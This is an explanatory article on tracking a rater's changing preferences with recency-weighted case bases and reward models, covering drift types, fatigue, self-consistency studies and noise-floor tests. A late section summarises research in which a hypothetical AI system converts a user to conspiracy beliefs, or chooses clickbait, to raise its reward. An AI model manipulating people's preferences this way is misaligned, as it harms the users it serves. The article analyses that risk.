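# Keeping up with a rater whose preferences change: recency-weighted case bases and retrained reward models

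## The problem and the two designs

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that predicts which of several options a person would choose from the person's past choices. Recommender systems depend on it, and so does the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Large systems usually pool many people's judgements. A personal system learns from one person, the rater, because tastes differ too much for a pooled answer to suit everyone. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026), a paper on adapting to users who change, cites a dataset of 1,500 people in which the same language model response can score 85 with one person and 40 with another.

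One person's preferences can also change over time, while their old judgements stay in the system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes standard preference training as working from a "static snapshot of preferences". Developers collect judgements once, and the model keeps following them after the user's preferences change. This staleness can make a model perform worse than chance. When Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy introduced a moderate shift into their users' preferences, a model without updates scored 0.480, compared with 0.537 for picking responses at random. Because the researchers created the shift themselves, these scores don't show how often real raters' preferences change that much.

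Suppose an editor wants a program to choose between draft summaries of news articles. In a weekly session, the editor reads 40 pairs of drafts and marks the better one in each. For the first ten sessions, the editor tends to prefer the longer, fuller draft. From session 11 on, the editor prefers shorter drafts, perhaps because readers have moved to their phones. The editor's dislike of factual errors stays the same throughout.

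### What a comparison records

In each comparison, the rater picks the better of two options. The record contains the context x (here the article), the two options a and b, and an answer y, which is 1 if the rater picked a and 0 if the rater picked b. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses this format. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which fits a separate model for each user, keeps only the two options and the answer. Neither format has a field for the date, which isn't needed if the rater's preferences never change.

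The usual way to turn such answers into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Every option has a positive strength π, and the probability that the rater prefers a to b is a's share of the two strengths, π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)). With the score s defined as the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

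P(a preferred to b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ gives a probability of 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when a leads by 1 point and 95% when a leads by 3. Only the gap between the scores matters. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves each probability unchanged. The model also assumes that the rater is consistent in one respect, which is that odds multiply along a chain. If the editor prefers a to b at odds of 2 to 1 and b to c at 3 to 1, the odds for a over c must be 6 to 1.

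The model predicts a probability, so it allows for a rater who sometimes gives the opposite answer. Variation like this is noise if it doesn't come from a lasting change in the rater's preferences.

### A case base: search, then vote

A case base stores the records and processes them only when a decision is due. When a new pair of drafts arrives, the program converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It compares the new pair with each stored pair and selects the k most similar. Each of these k cases counts as a vote for the new draft that resembles the editor's earlier choice. Because the order of drafts within a pair is arbitrary, the program first matches the drafts in each stored pair to those in the new pair, and reverses the vote if they were stored in the opposite order. If k is 5 and four votes go to the longer draft, the program picks that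 draft, and 4/5 is a rough estimate of the probability that the editor would agree.

Neighbours' votes can have different weights, for example so that closer neighbours count for more. In *Designing to Forget*, Zheng, Tai and Yeh (2026) write the general form as a weighted sum of the neighbours' answers, with weights that add up to 1.

This approach has long been known as case-based reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described a cycle of four steps: retrieve similar cases, reuse their solution, revise it if it fails, and retain the result. A new case can be used as soon as it is stored. The simplest version is plain voting among cases stored as lists of numbers, which they noted needs a relatively large number of cases because it has no general knowledge to use. Current systems for language models have the same basic structure. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026)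 describes one that adds every finished case to a bank and retrieves the three whose embeddings are closest to the new problem, although its cases are mathematics problems, not preferences.

The drawback of a case base is the computation it needs for each decision. *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, a survey of document classification, calls such methods by their usual name, "lazy learners", and criticizes them because they must rank the entire store for each new document. This hardly matters for one editor making 40 comparisons a week, since the store holds only 2,080 records after a year.

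### A reward model: fit, then score

A reward model is a function that takes a draft and returns one number, its score. Its adjustable parameters are fitted in advance, before it scores new drafts. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, current reward models are typically language models with a small extra layer that outputs the score.

To fit the reward model, the program scores both drafts in a comparison, subtracts the rejected draft's score from the chosen draft's, and applies the logistic function to the difference. The result is the probability that the model assigns to the editor's actual choice. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.22 for a choice the model gave 80% and 1.61 for one it gave 20%. The program then adjusts the parameters to lower the total penalty over all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)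 describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. The model should be judged by how well it predicts comparisons that were not used to fit it.

After fitting, the program scores new drafts without looking up the comparisons. It can rank drafts unlike any in the archive if its parameters have captured a general preference, such as one for longer drafts. One person's judgements provide little data for learning such preferences. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Adapts to Any* that a separate model trained from scratch on a few comparisons overfits, meaning it reproduces those answers but predicts new ones badly. In their design, all users share a set of basic reward functions, and each user has only a short list of weights that set how much each function counts.

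### When one old judgement becomes wrong

Suppose that in session 4 the editor chose a long draft over a short one purely for its length, and that this choice is now a bad guide to the editor's preferences. Deleting the record from the case base, or multiplying its vote by a number below 1, corrects this from the next decision onward. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) called such deletion trivial for nearest-neighbour methods.

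The reward model doesn't store that judgement in any one place. Each comparison shifted the parameters a little during fitting, along with all the others, so deleting the record from the archive changes no score until someone refits the model. Zheng and colleagues formulate exact removal as finding the parameters that minimise the total penalty over the remaining data. Down-weighting also requires a refit, with that comparison's penalty multiplied by, say, 0.5. Ginart and colleagues noted that linear models have fast formulas for removing a data point, so a personal model with a handful of weights may refit almost at once, while a large network may need a compute-intensive training run or an approximate correction.

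The case base is convenient but less accurate, at least on photographs. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, an image-recognition network correctly classified 68.9% of the pictures in the ImageNet benchmark, while nearest-neighbour voting on the same network's features got 66.9% right.

Both of these works concern privacy, where someone withdraws consent and the request identifies the records to remove. The same removal methods can be used when preferences change, but there is no list of records to remove, because no editor goes back through 400 old answers to mark the ones that no longer hold. The usual substitute is age, applied through a window (count only recent judgements) or a discount factor (shrink each judgement's weight as it gets older). Age is a crude substitute because a judgement can be as old as the outdated ones and still be correct, such as one from session 4 in which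 an accurate long draft beat a short one full of errors.

### Which changes count as drift

Schlimmer and Granger introduced the term "concept drift" in 1986 for changes of this kind in a stream of data. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define it through the joint probability of inputs and answers, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x).

For a rater, x now stands for the whole question (the article and the two drafts) and y for the answer. P(x) describes which questions turn up, and P(y|x) describes how the rater answers a given question. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses "real" drift only for a change in P(y|x) and calls a change in P(x) "virtual" drift. In its example, someone reading property news while looking for a home finds articles on dwelling houses relevant and articles on holiday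 homes irrelevant. After the purchase the reverse is true, which is real drift. If a crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses but the reader's interests stay the same, the drift is virtual.

Preference drift is a lasting change in the probability that the rater prefers one given option to another. A simple tally of choices can shift without any drift if the options change. For example, a second editor might always want summaries of about 100 words. While the drafts run from 40 to 100 words, this editor picks the longer one every time. If the drafting program then starts to produce drafts of 100 to 200 words, the editor picks the shorter one every time, even though the editor's preference hasn't changed.

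Separating the two kinds of change is useful for a personal system, although Žliobaitė (2010), in a survey also titled *Learning under Concept Drift*, saw little practical point in it because Bayes' rule ties the probability of an answer to the distribution of the inputs. If only P(x) has changed, the old judgements are still true, even if they cover the new questions thinly, and discarding them loses evidence. If P(y|x) has changed, some of the old judgements are now false, and the system needs fresh answers from the rater because the inputs alone cannot reveal this change.

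Drift also differs in its course over time. Žliobaitė illustrates the patterns with a newspaper reader called Kate:

- *Abrupt drift.* Kate gets an assignment to write about meat prices in New Zealand, and from that day she wants news about them. The first editor's change at session 11 is of this type.
- *Gradual drift.* Kate is thinking of buying a flat and reads property news more and more often, with her old interests still showing in between. If w is the share of occasions on which the new taste governs, the probability of an answer is (1 − w) times the old probability plus w times the new one, and w climbs from 0 to 1.
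- *Recurring drift.* Kate looks up the biographies of Formula 1 drivers in the days after a race, then loses interest until another race. An editor who wants short bulletins during elections and full summaries in quiet months is a similar case. Judgements that were wrong last month become right again, which makes permanent deletion a risky response.

Preferences can also change through incremental drift, a series of steps too small to notice individually, as when an editor's ideal length shifts by a few words every week. Yes-or-no answers distinguish this poorly from gradual drift. An editor who picks the longer draft half the time may be switching between two firm tastes or may have become indifferent, and any single answer is equally likely under both explanations.

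An isolated odd answer is not drift, but Žliobaitė points out that the first few answers that reflect a gradual change in taste are easy to mistake for random noise.

### Why a fixed model mistakes the change for noise

The table illustrates the difficulty with a calculated example for the first editor. Every pair contains one longer and one shorter draft. The editor picks the longer one 80% of the time through session 10 and 20% of the time from session 11 on, and the answers match these rates exactly. The reward model has a single parameter, the score advantage of the longer draft, and is refit every week on all the answers so far. The best-fitting advantage reproduces the overall share of "longer" answers.

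| After session | Comparisons | "Longer" answers | Fitted advantage of the longer draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 320 (80%) | 1.39 |
| 12 | 480 | 336 (70%) | 0.85 |
| 15 | 600 | 360 (60%) | 0.41 |
| 20 | 800 | 400 (50%) | 0.00 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 480 (40%) | −0.41 |

The editor's true figure from session 11 on is −1.39. Throughout sessions 11 to 20, the model still recommends the longer draft, which the editor picks in 8 of 40 pairs. Canceling ten weeks of old answers takes ten weeks of new ones, and even after session 30 the model's predicted probability that the editor will pick the shorter draft is only 60%.

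The fitting procedure explains why. Each answer pulls on the parameter with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer. After session 15, the 360 "longer" answers pull with a force of 0.4 each and the 240 "shorter" answers with 0.6 each, so the fit settles with a total of 144 on each side. The order of the answers doesn't affect this balance. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) states the underlying assumption that, in the plain model, repeated results for the same pair are independent draws with one fixed probability. Under that assumption, the model can't distinguish an editor who reversed preference at session 11 from one who always had a weak preference and produced the same totals. It can only treat the conflicting answers as noise, so it becomes less confident in "longer" when it should switch to predicting "shorter".

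The dates of the comparisons would show whether the editor was indifferent or had changed preference. An indifferent editor would pick the longer draft about 200 times in the first 400 comparisons, give or take 10 or 20, and this editor picked it 320 times. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which treats shifting preferences as something to model in their own right, objects in general to treating such change as noise or the result of a badly specified model.

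A case base searched by content alone has the same problem. After session 15, two thirds of its records date from before the change. If the five nearest neighbours act as a random sample of the case base, each records a preference for the longer draft with probability 0.6, and their majority vote picks the longer draft 68% of the time. The editor now wants the longer draft in only one pair out of five.

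## Why a rater's answers change, and which changes to follow

If readers had moved to their phones, the first editor had a good reason to switch to shorter drafts at session 11. But an editor who began doing the comparisons late at night that week, and picked whichever draft took less time to read, would have given the same answers. The system should recommend shorter drafts in the first case, but in the second it should probably keep recommending longer ones, which the editor would choose again after a night's sleep. A window or a discount factor can't distinguish the two cases, because it uses only the age of each judgement.

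Whether a system should follow a change is a separate question from whether the change lasts. An editor under strain for a year may give answers all year that they would later disown. A preference for short bulletins during an election ends within weeks, but the system should follow it until then.

### New information, experience and revised standards

New information tends to cause an abrupt, lasting change in a rater's preferences. Suppose the editor sees figures showing that most readers stop after 80 words. From that day the editor prefers shorter drafts but still rejects factual errors. The system should follow this change at once, but only in comparisons where length matters. The old judgements should stay in the archive at a low weight, in case the figures turn out to be wrong.

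Experience changes a rater's answers more slowly. Someone who has never compared summaries may have no settled view about length and may form one only by choosing. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, draw on earlier psychological research suggesting that people can start with complicated decision rules and simplify them as they make more choices. Such a rater's answers should vary a good deal in the first sessions and then settle, so a learner should favour the later ones. The early answers mostly reflect hesitation, which makes them weak evidence of any preference, including an opposite one. Judgements made after the preference has settled should not be discounted for their age, so a fixed discount factor would waste good answers.

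A rater can also revise the standard itself. After publishing an embarrassing correction, the editor might decide that one unsupported claim rules out a draft, however well written it is. A deliberate decision like this shows up as an abrupt change. A standard can also slide without any decision, and exam researchers have studied that kind of movement for years. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, reviews evidence that some graders stay equally strict while others become gradually stricter or more lenient over hours or days. Uto's model describes the movement as a random walk:

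β(t) ~ N(β(t−1), σ).

Here β(t) is the grader's severity in period t. It follows a normal distribution centred on the severity in the previous period, and σ is the typical size of that grader's change from one period to the next. A σ near zero means the grader's severity hardly changes.

Testing organisations treat gradual drift in a rater's scores as error. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes the common check, in which graders later rescore a set of old responses. An exam has a written rubric, so a grader who drifts from it is wrong by definition. A personal system usually has no rubric apart from the rater, so the same drift could be carelessness or better judgement. It is reasonable to follow the drift if the rater sees an early and a late judgement side by side and stands by the late one.

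### Fatigue within a session

Fatigue builds up during a session and wears off with rest, so its effect should rise and fall repeatedly over several weeks. A learner shouldn't follow it. Most measurements of fatigue come from exam scoring, where researchers can check a grader's work against an agreed score.

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters who scored spoken answers from TOEFL, an English test, in shifts and sessions of different lengths. Of about 14,000 recordings, 5,446 already had a "true" score. Raters with shorter shifts or sessions were more accurate and more consistent on average. The best results came from a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions.

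The largest dataset covers eight years of grading at a US university. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, found that assignments graded later in a batch received lower scores and less polite comments. ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment* reports that the 50th to 60th assignments scored about 3.5 points out of 100 lower than the first ten. Canvas, the university's teaching platform, sorts students by surname, so students late in the alphabet were usually graded last and scored lower. When graders worked from Z to A, students early in the alphabet scored lower instead, which suggests that the grading order caused the gap, not the students' work. Pei and colleagues also found more complaints about the later grades and took this as a sign of worse grading, although students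 may complain about a low grade even when it is fair.

*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* offers a cleaner comparison, because examiners in clinical exams scored identical recordings at different points in the sequence. They scored the same performance 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they saw it late than when they saw it early. The rest of the exam data showed no significant linear trend.

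Rest can also make raters less accurate. In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found that essay raters for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, became less accurate the more days they had been away from scoring. Drift can have very little effect when a result combines many graders' scores. In Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, essay graders became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others, but the estimated net effect was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. A system with a single rater has no other raters' scores to average out the drift.

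These results don't carry over directly to comparisons. A tired grader who takes 3.5 points off every essay still ranks the essays in the same order, and the deduction cancels out in the Bradley-Terry model. Fatigue would have to affect comparisons in some other way, such as by making the rater guess. If an editor who picks the longer draft 80% of the time when alert chooses at random in a quarter of comparisons when tired, the share falls to 72.5%, so the preference looks weaker but doesn't reverse. If the tired editor instead always picks the shorter draft in that quarter because it is quicker to read, the share falls to 60%, and a few long sessions could be mistaken for drift. These percentages are calculated from the example, because the scoring studies measured scores rather than pairwise choices.

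A personal system can limit the problem by keeping sessions short and recording each comparison's position in the session. If the editor's answers change in the last ten comparisons of every session and change back at the start of the next, the system should give the late answers less weight, even when they are recent.

### Mood, stress and context

Mood and stress don't change on a regular schedule. A bad mood may have passed by the next session, while a stressful period at work can last for months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that sustained strain leads raters to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on people's comparisons.) No direct evidence from preference raters supports this yet. They base the hypothesis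 on reports about content moderators and similar workers, who see distressing material under pressure and with little support.

The underlying arithmetic is simple. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater in a normal state prefers option a, δ the amount by which strain shifts it, and f the share of judgements that the rater makes under strain. The average probability in the data is then

p = p₀ + fδ.

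If a rater's state varies at random around the normal one, its effects average out as the data grow, but the effect of a persistent state remains. For example, if f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and a reward model that fits this exactly moves the score gap by 0.12.

Recency weighting can enlarge this shift, because f becomes the strained share of only the judgements that still count. If the last ten of the editor's 50 weeks were bad, f is 0.2 over the whole archive. A ten-week window removes stale judgements, but it also removes every judgement from the editor's normal state. This raises f to 1, so the 50% preference becomes 65% and the score gap moves by 0.62.

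Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, the most direct of which is that a rater's liking for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires data that companies keep private, so the public audit they propose would examine finished language models instead. It would use 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, with at least five responses to each. A pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. The pilot could show whether the measures of sympathy and validation work, but not whether raters' stress caused any difference. With only one rater, the system could check the effect of stress more directly by asking the editor to rate their own stress at the start of each session and comparing their answers across stress levels.

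A learner generally shouldn't follow a rater's mood unless the rater will use the result in the same mood, as when choosing what music to play now. The editor's bad afternoon shouldn't affect the summaries, because they go to other people.

Changes that come from context need different treatment, because the learner should follow them only within the context where they occur. Suppose the editor prefers short drafts for the phone edition and long ones for the weekend paper. If the system doesn't record which edition each comparison was for, the editor's preferences seem to drift back and forth. If the system includes the edition in each question, the apparent drift disappears.

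Some contexts come only from how the system asks its questions. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) distinguishes two ways earlier essays can distort a rating. After a poor essay, a good one may get a higher mark than it deserves (a contrast effect) or a lower one (an assimilation effect). The clinical exam study tested for contrast effects and found none, so they aren't universal. These effects pass within a few questions. A learner should ignore them, and shuffling the order of the drafts keeps them from always favouring the same kind of draft.

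### How often people contradict themselves

People often change an answer even when the question stays the same. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers labeled 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and repeated the work two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds gave the same label 74.2% of the time. Self-agreement ranged from 69.2% for judging sentiment to 80.5% for deciding whether an expression refers to something, and the most consistent person reached 81.5%. Earlier annotators had disagreed on the texts chosen for the study, so people would probably contradict themselves less on ordinary texts.

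Abercrombie and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found two studies, from 2010 and 2017, in which inconsistency grew with the time between the two answers. Drift would produce this pattern, but so would memory, because people can repeat an answer they remember giving a few minutes ago.

To find out why people were inconsistent, the same team had two researchers mark each text as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. On some tasks the two barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa as low as 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their final marks didn't explain which texts people changed their answers on.

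The study by Keswani and colleagues is closer to a personal preference system, because it used comparisons and followed each person over several sessions. Participants saw two hypothetical patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants, life years gained from a transplant and past violent crimes. A session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, with an average of 45 hours between sessions. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five sessions.

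Six of the comparisons were repeated items, which appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. In the two easiest items, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, the features split four to four.

*Response stability* is the proportion of times a participant gave their more common answer to a repeated item. Someone who saw an item ten times and chose patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on harder items.

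These percentages measure how often participants gave their less frequent answer, so they can't be compared directly with the 26% flip rate above. If a person independently gives the less frequent answer with probability q each time, two showings produce different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). A q of 6% corresponds to a flip rate of 11%, and a q of 20% to 32%. The kidney participants therefore weren't clearly more consistent than the text annotators.

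*Model stability* measures whether the person's decision rule changed. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to that participant's 60 answers. They then had the models from two sessions predict the answers to 10,000 random comparisons and counted how often the predictions matched. With a correction for matches by chance, the formula is

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

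If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, their agreement corrected for chance is 0.70. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12). Low model stability doesn't prove that the person's rule changed. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, and a rater who often answers at random will produce a different fitted model each time even if their preferences don't change.

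The researchers divided participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups. "Stable" here means only more stable than the typical participant.

| Answers to repeated items | Fitted decision rule | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Simple rules that became simpler, with more weight on the main feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same trend, from a more complex start |
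| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features, with weights that kept shifting |

In the last group, the cumulative shift in the weights rose strongly with the number of sessions (a correlation of 0.74). Part of that rise is automatic, because the measure adds up squared changes and so can never fall. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have treated each comparison separately or answered more randomly. Participants in this group also responded faster than those with unstable answers but a stable rule.

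Unstable raters were harder to predict. For each person, the researchers trained a small neural network with a Bradley-Terry output on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The networks' error rate was 0.16 higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 0.05 for GPT-2, an older language model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups.

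Some of the 0.16 is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong on 20% of such items. The team trained models on one session and tested them on later ones to see whether they went stale. Among people unstable on both measures, errors increased significantly with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions used. The study lasted a little over eight days for those who completed it, so it can't show how far preferences move in a year. The participants were also laypeople judging invented patients.

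### Fatigue or a settled view

Nearly half the participants moved toward simpler rules. Keswani and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 2.08 when eight features matter equally, 0.69 when two do, and zero when only one matters. Entropy fell over the sessions in both groups with stable answers.

One explanation is mental fatigue. Participants had to read eight features for each of two patients, 60 times over, and could save effort by looking only at the feature they considered most important. If so, a system should learn from the earlier sessions, when the person weighed all the features. The other explanation is that participants worked out what they cared about and stopped attending to the rest. In that case, the later sessions are the better guide.

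Both explanations predict that the main feature will gain weight. If each answer is as likely under one explanation as under the other, then by Bayes' rule, collecting more answers won't change their relative odds. A statistical test can show that the change is bigger than noise without showing which explanation is right. The 45-hour gap doesn't settle the matter either, because ordinary tiredness should pass in that time but boredom with the survey might not.

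At the end of the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers tended to report that more features mattered than their choices reflected. This hints that they were taking a shortcut, but it would also happen if people are simply bad at describing their own decisions. When participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words, the groups didn't differ significantly in how well their accounts matched their choices.

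High entropy is just as ambiguous, because a rater who keeps using many features may have no settled preference yet or may believe that every case deserves full consideration. Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems need people's reasons as well as their choices. In the editor's case, the system could ask an extra question whenever an answer contradicts several earlier ones: "You used to prefer the longer draft in cases like this. What changed?" The reply may be inaccurate, but it can help distinguish between explanations that fit the choices equally well.

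### When the system causes the change

An editor who reads only short summaries for a year may come to find long ones tiresome. We would expect preferences that change in this way to move gradually toward whatever the system already recommends, starting after it begins to make decisions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as influencing a person if the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. With only one editor, we can't observe how the preferences would have developed in that case.

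Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. The standard version uses one fixed reward function to score every step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for everything in the person's mind that affects the scoring, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both θ and the outside world. The same person can then score the same step differently as θ changes, so the designer has to choose which θ to use for scoring.

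In their example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. By Bob's original preferences, the first one scores −100. Once he believes, each further one scores 100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them is ahead by the third step, so its best plan is to convert him. Converting him raises the total that the designer told it to maximize, and the system has no separate goal of changing his mind.

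Fresh data may not correct this. If the system learns from Bob after his conversion, the best plan by his new preferences is to keep him a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and say that periodic retraining may fail to undo it, because Bob would state the same preference again. The argument seems to extend to recency-weighted case bases, though they didn't analyse one. With a short window, every judgement that counts was made after the system began choosing what the editor read. Older judgements may predict the editor's next answer badly, but they are the only record of the editor's taste before the system arrived, which is a reason to archive them even at zero weight.

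Making a system plan less far ahead only partly helps. A system that plans only for the next step can't carry out a scheme that takes several steps, but it can still choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead would take that loss into account, but would also find more ways to influence the user. These results come from small invented examples, which show that the failures are possible but not how often they happen. A program that picks one of two drafts makes no long-term plans, so slow habituation seems a more likely problem for the editor than anything like Bob's conversion.

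A learner shouldn't reject every preference the system has shaped. People use tutoring and therapy programs because they want to change. The editor might likewise be glad to have learned from the system that a short summary can be complete. If the editor knows about the influence and accepts it, the learner should follow the new preference as readily as one that came from a colleague's advice.

### The latest preference, an earlier one or a considered one

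Even if we knew exactly why a rater's answers changed, people would still disagree about which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue and find a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | What the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
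| Final reward | The preferences held at the end, applied to the whole period | Disregards every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The preferences held at the start | Locks them in and may make the later person unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the system | Can't aim for improvement beyond that course and can still cause unwanted influence |
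| Constrained real-time reward | Preferences at each moment, without altering their natural course | May permit almost no action |
| Myopic reward | Present preferences, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and weakens the system |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

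Recency weighting favors a rater's latest preference. The usual argument for this is that the rater's present self lives with the result and often knows more than before. Following the latest preference also respects autonomy. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. As an adult, she has the right to make that choice.

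Yet Alice gave her first instruction to bind her later self, and she can't do that with an assistant that always obeys the latest request. This is the best argument for following an earlier preference, but it is much weaker when the person didn't mean to make a commitment. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage the patterns even after he might have begun to question them. The editor's 320 early votes for longer drafts are more like Charlie's preferences than Alice's instruction, since the editor was describing a taste and made no commitment.

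Many people would choose a third answer, the preference that the rater holds on reflection, when informed and rested. This preference filters out fatigue and passing moods while keeping what the rater has learned. But no one can observe it directly, and a person may reach different conclusions on two equally calm days. In the table's terms it is a privileged reward, and somebody has to make the normative choice of how much information and rest count as "reflection".

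The system can approximate this by showing the rater two of their own conflicting judgements, at the start of a session and without its own recommendation, and letting them decide which should stand. This takes the rater's time, so how often to do it depends on the stakes. Keswani and colleagues contrast a recommender that misjudges someone's taste in films with a system that allocates medical resources by a policy its user has since replaced with a fairer one. For summaries, following recent answers from short sessions is a defensible default, because a mistake leads to a few poor drafts and the editor can correct it the next week. A system that helps decide who receives a kidney shouldn't adopt a changed rule until the person has confirmed it.

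## Testing whether a change is drift or noise

Suppose the editor picked the longer draft of a pair in session 4 and picks the shorter one when the same pair comes up again in session 12. One reversal is weak evidence of drift, because people also contradict themselves when their preferences haven't changed. The program first has to measure how often this editor reverses an answer when a pair is repeated too soon for a preference to have changed. That rate is the noise floor, and drift should push the reversal rate above it. Lu and colleagues don't treat a measured change as evidence of drift until a hypothesis test shows how easily noise could have produced it.

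### Measuring the noise floor

The program can measure the floor by showing the editor some pairs twice within a session and recording how often the answer changes. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether annotators' answers express preferences at all, recommends leaving at least 20 other items between the two showings and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. If the editor's true flip rate is 30%, the measured rate will usually fall between 10% and 50%.

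The formula that gave the kidney participants' flip rates also shows what to expect over time from a rater whose preferences stay the same. If the editor picks the longer draft of a certain pair with a fixed probability p, independently each time, a flip in either direction has probability p(1 − p), and the flip rate is

2p(1 − p).

This formula doesn't include time, so an editor with a p of 80% flips on 32% of repeats whether the two answers are ten minutes or ten months apart. The flip rate is highest, at 50%, when p is 50%. p varies between pairs, but the average flip rate over a fixed set of pairs still doesn't depend on the interval. If flips are more common at long intervals than at short ones, either p has changed or the answers weren't independent.

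A noise floor of about 30% seems realistic for comparisons of text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared language model responses to their own past queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The other 32% is an upper limit on the flip rate, because some of those second answers may have been "about the same" rather than reversals. Three days is a short time for a lasting change of taste, so most of the reversals were probably noise.

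Agreement was 73.9% where people had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance, but it fits the formula, since p should be closer to 50% when the preference is slight. A program that records how strongly the editor prefers a draft can use that strength to guess which pairs will be noisy.

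Verdicts can flip without any drift. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two language model judges reversed about 14% of their verdicts when nothing about the responses had changed. The rate varied widely across 29 tasks, and each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of them. Flip rates probably vary across human raters' pairs too, so the short-interval and long-interval repeats should contain the same mix of easy and hard pairs. If the hard pairs all end up in the long-interval group, the result will look like drift.

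Carelessness also causes flips. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and the study included catch items whose two responses were identical. Annotators gave 46 of these 48 items the expected top score. An editor can't pick the better of two identical drafts, so a comparison system would need a different check, such as a good draft paired with one that breaks off mid-sentence. If the editor fails several of these checks in one session, the program should leave that session's repeats out of the test.

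### Comparing short and long intervals

Suppose the probability of picking the longer draft moves from p to q between the two showings. The flip rate becomes p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For the first editor, whose probability fell from 80% to 20% at session 11, it rises from 32% to 68%. If the floor is the average of the within-session flip rates before and after the change, the excess has a simple form:

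long-interval flip rate − floor = (p − q)².

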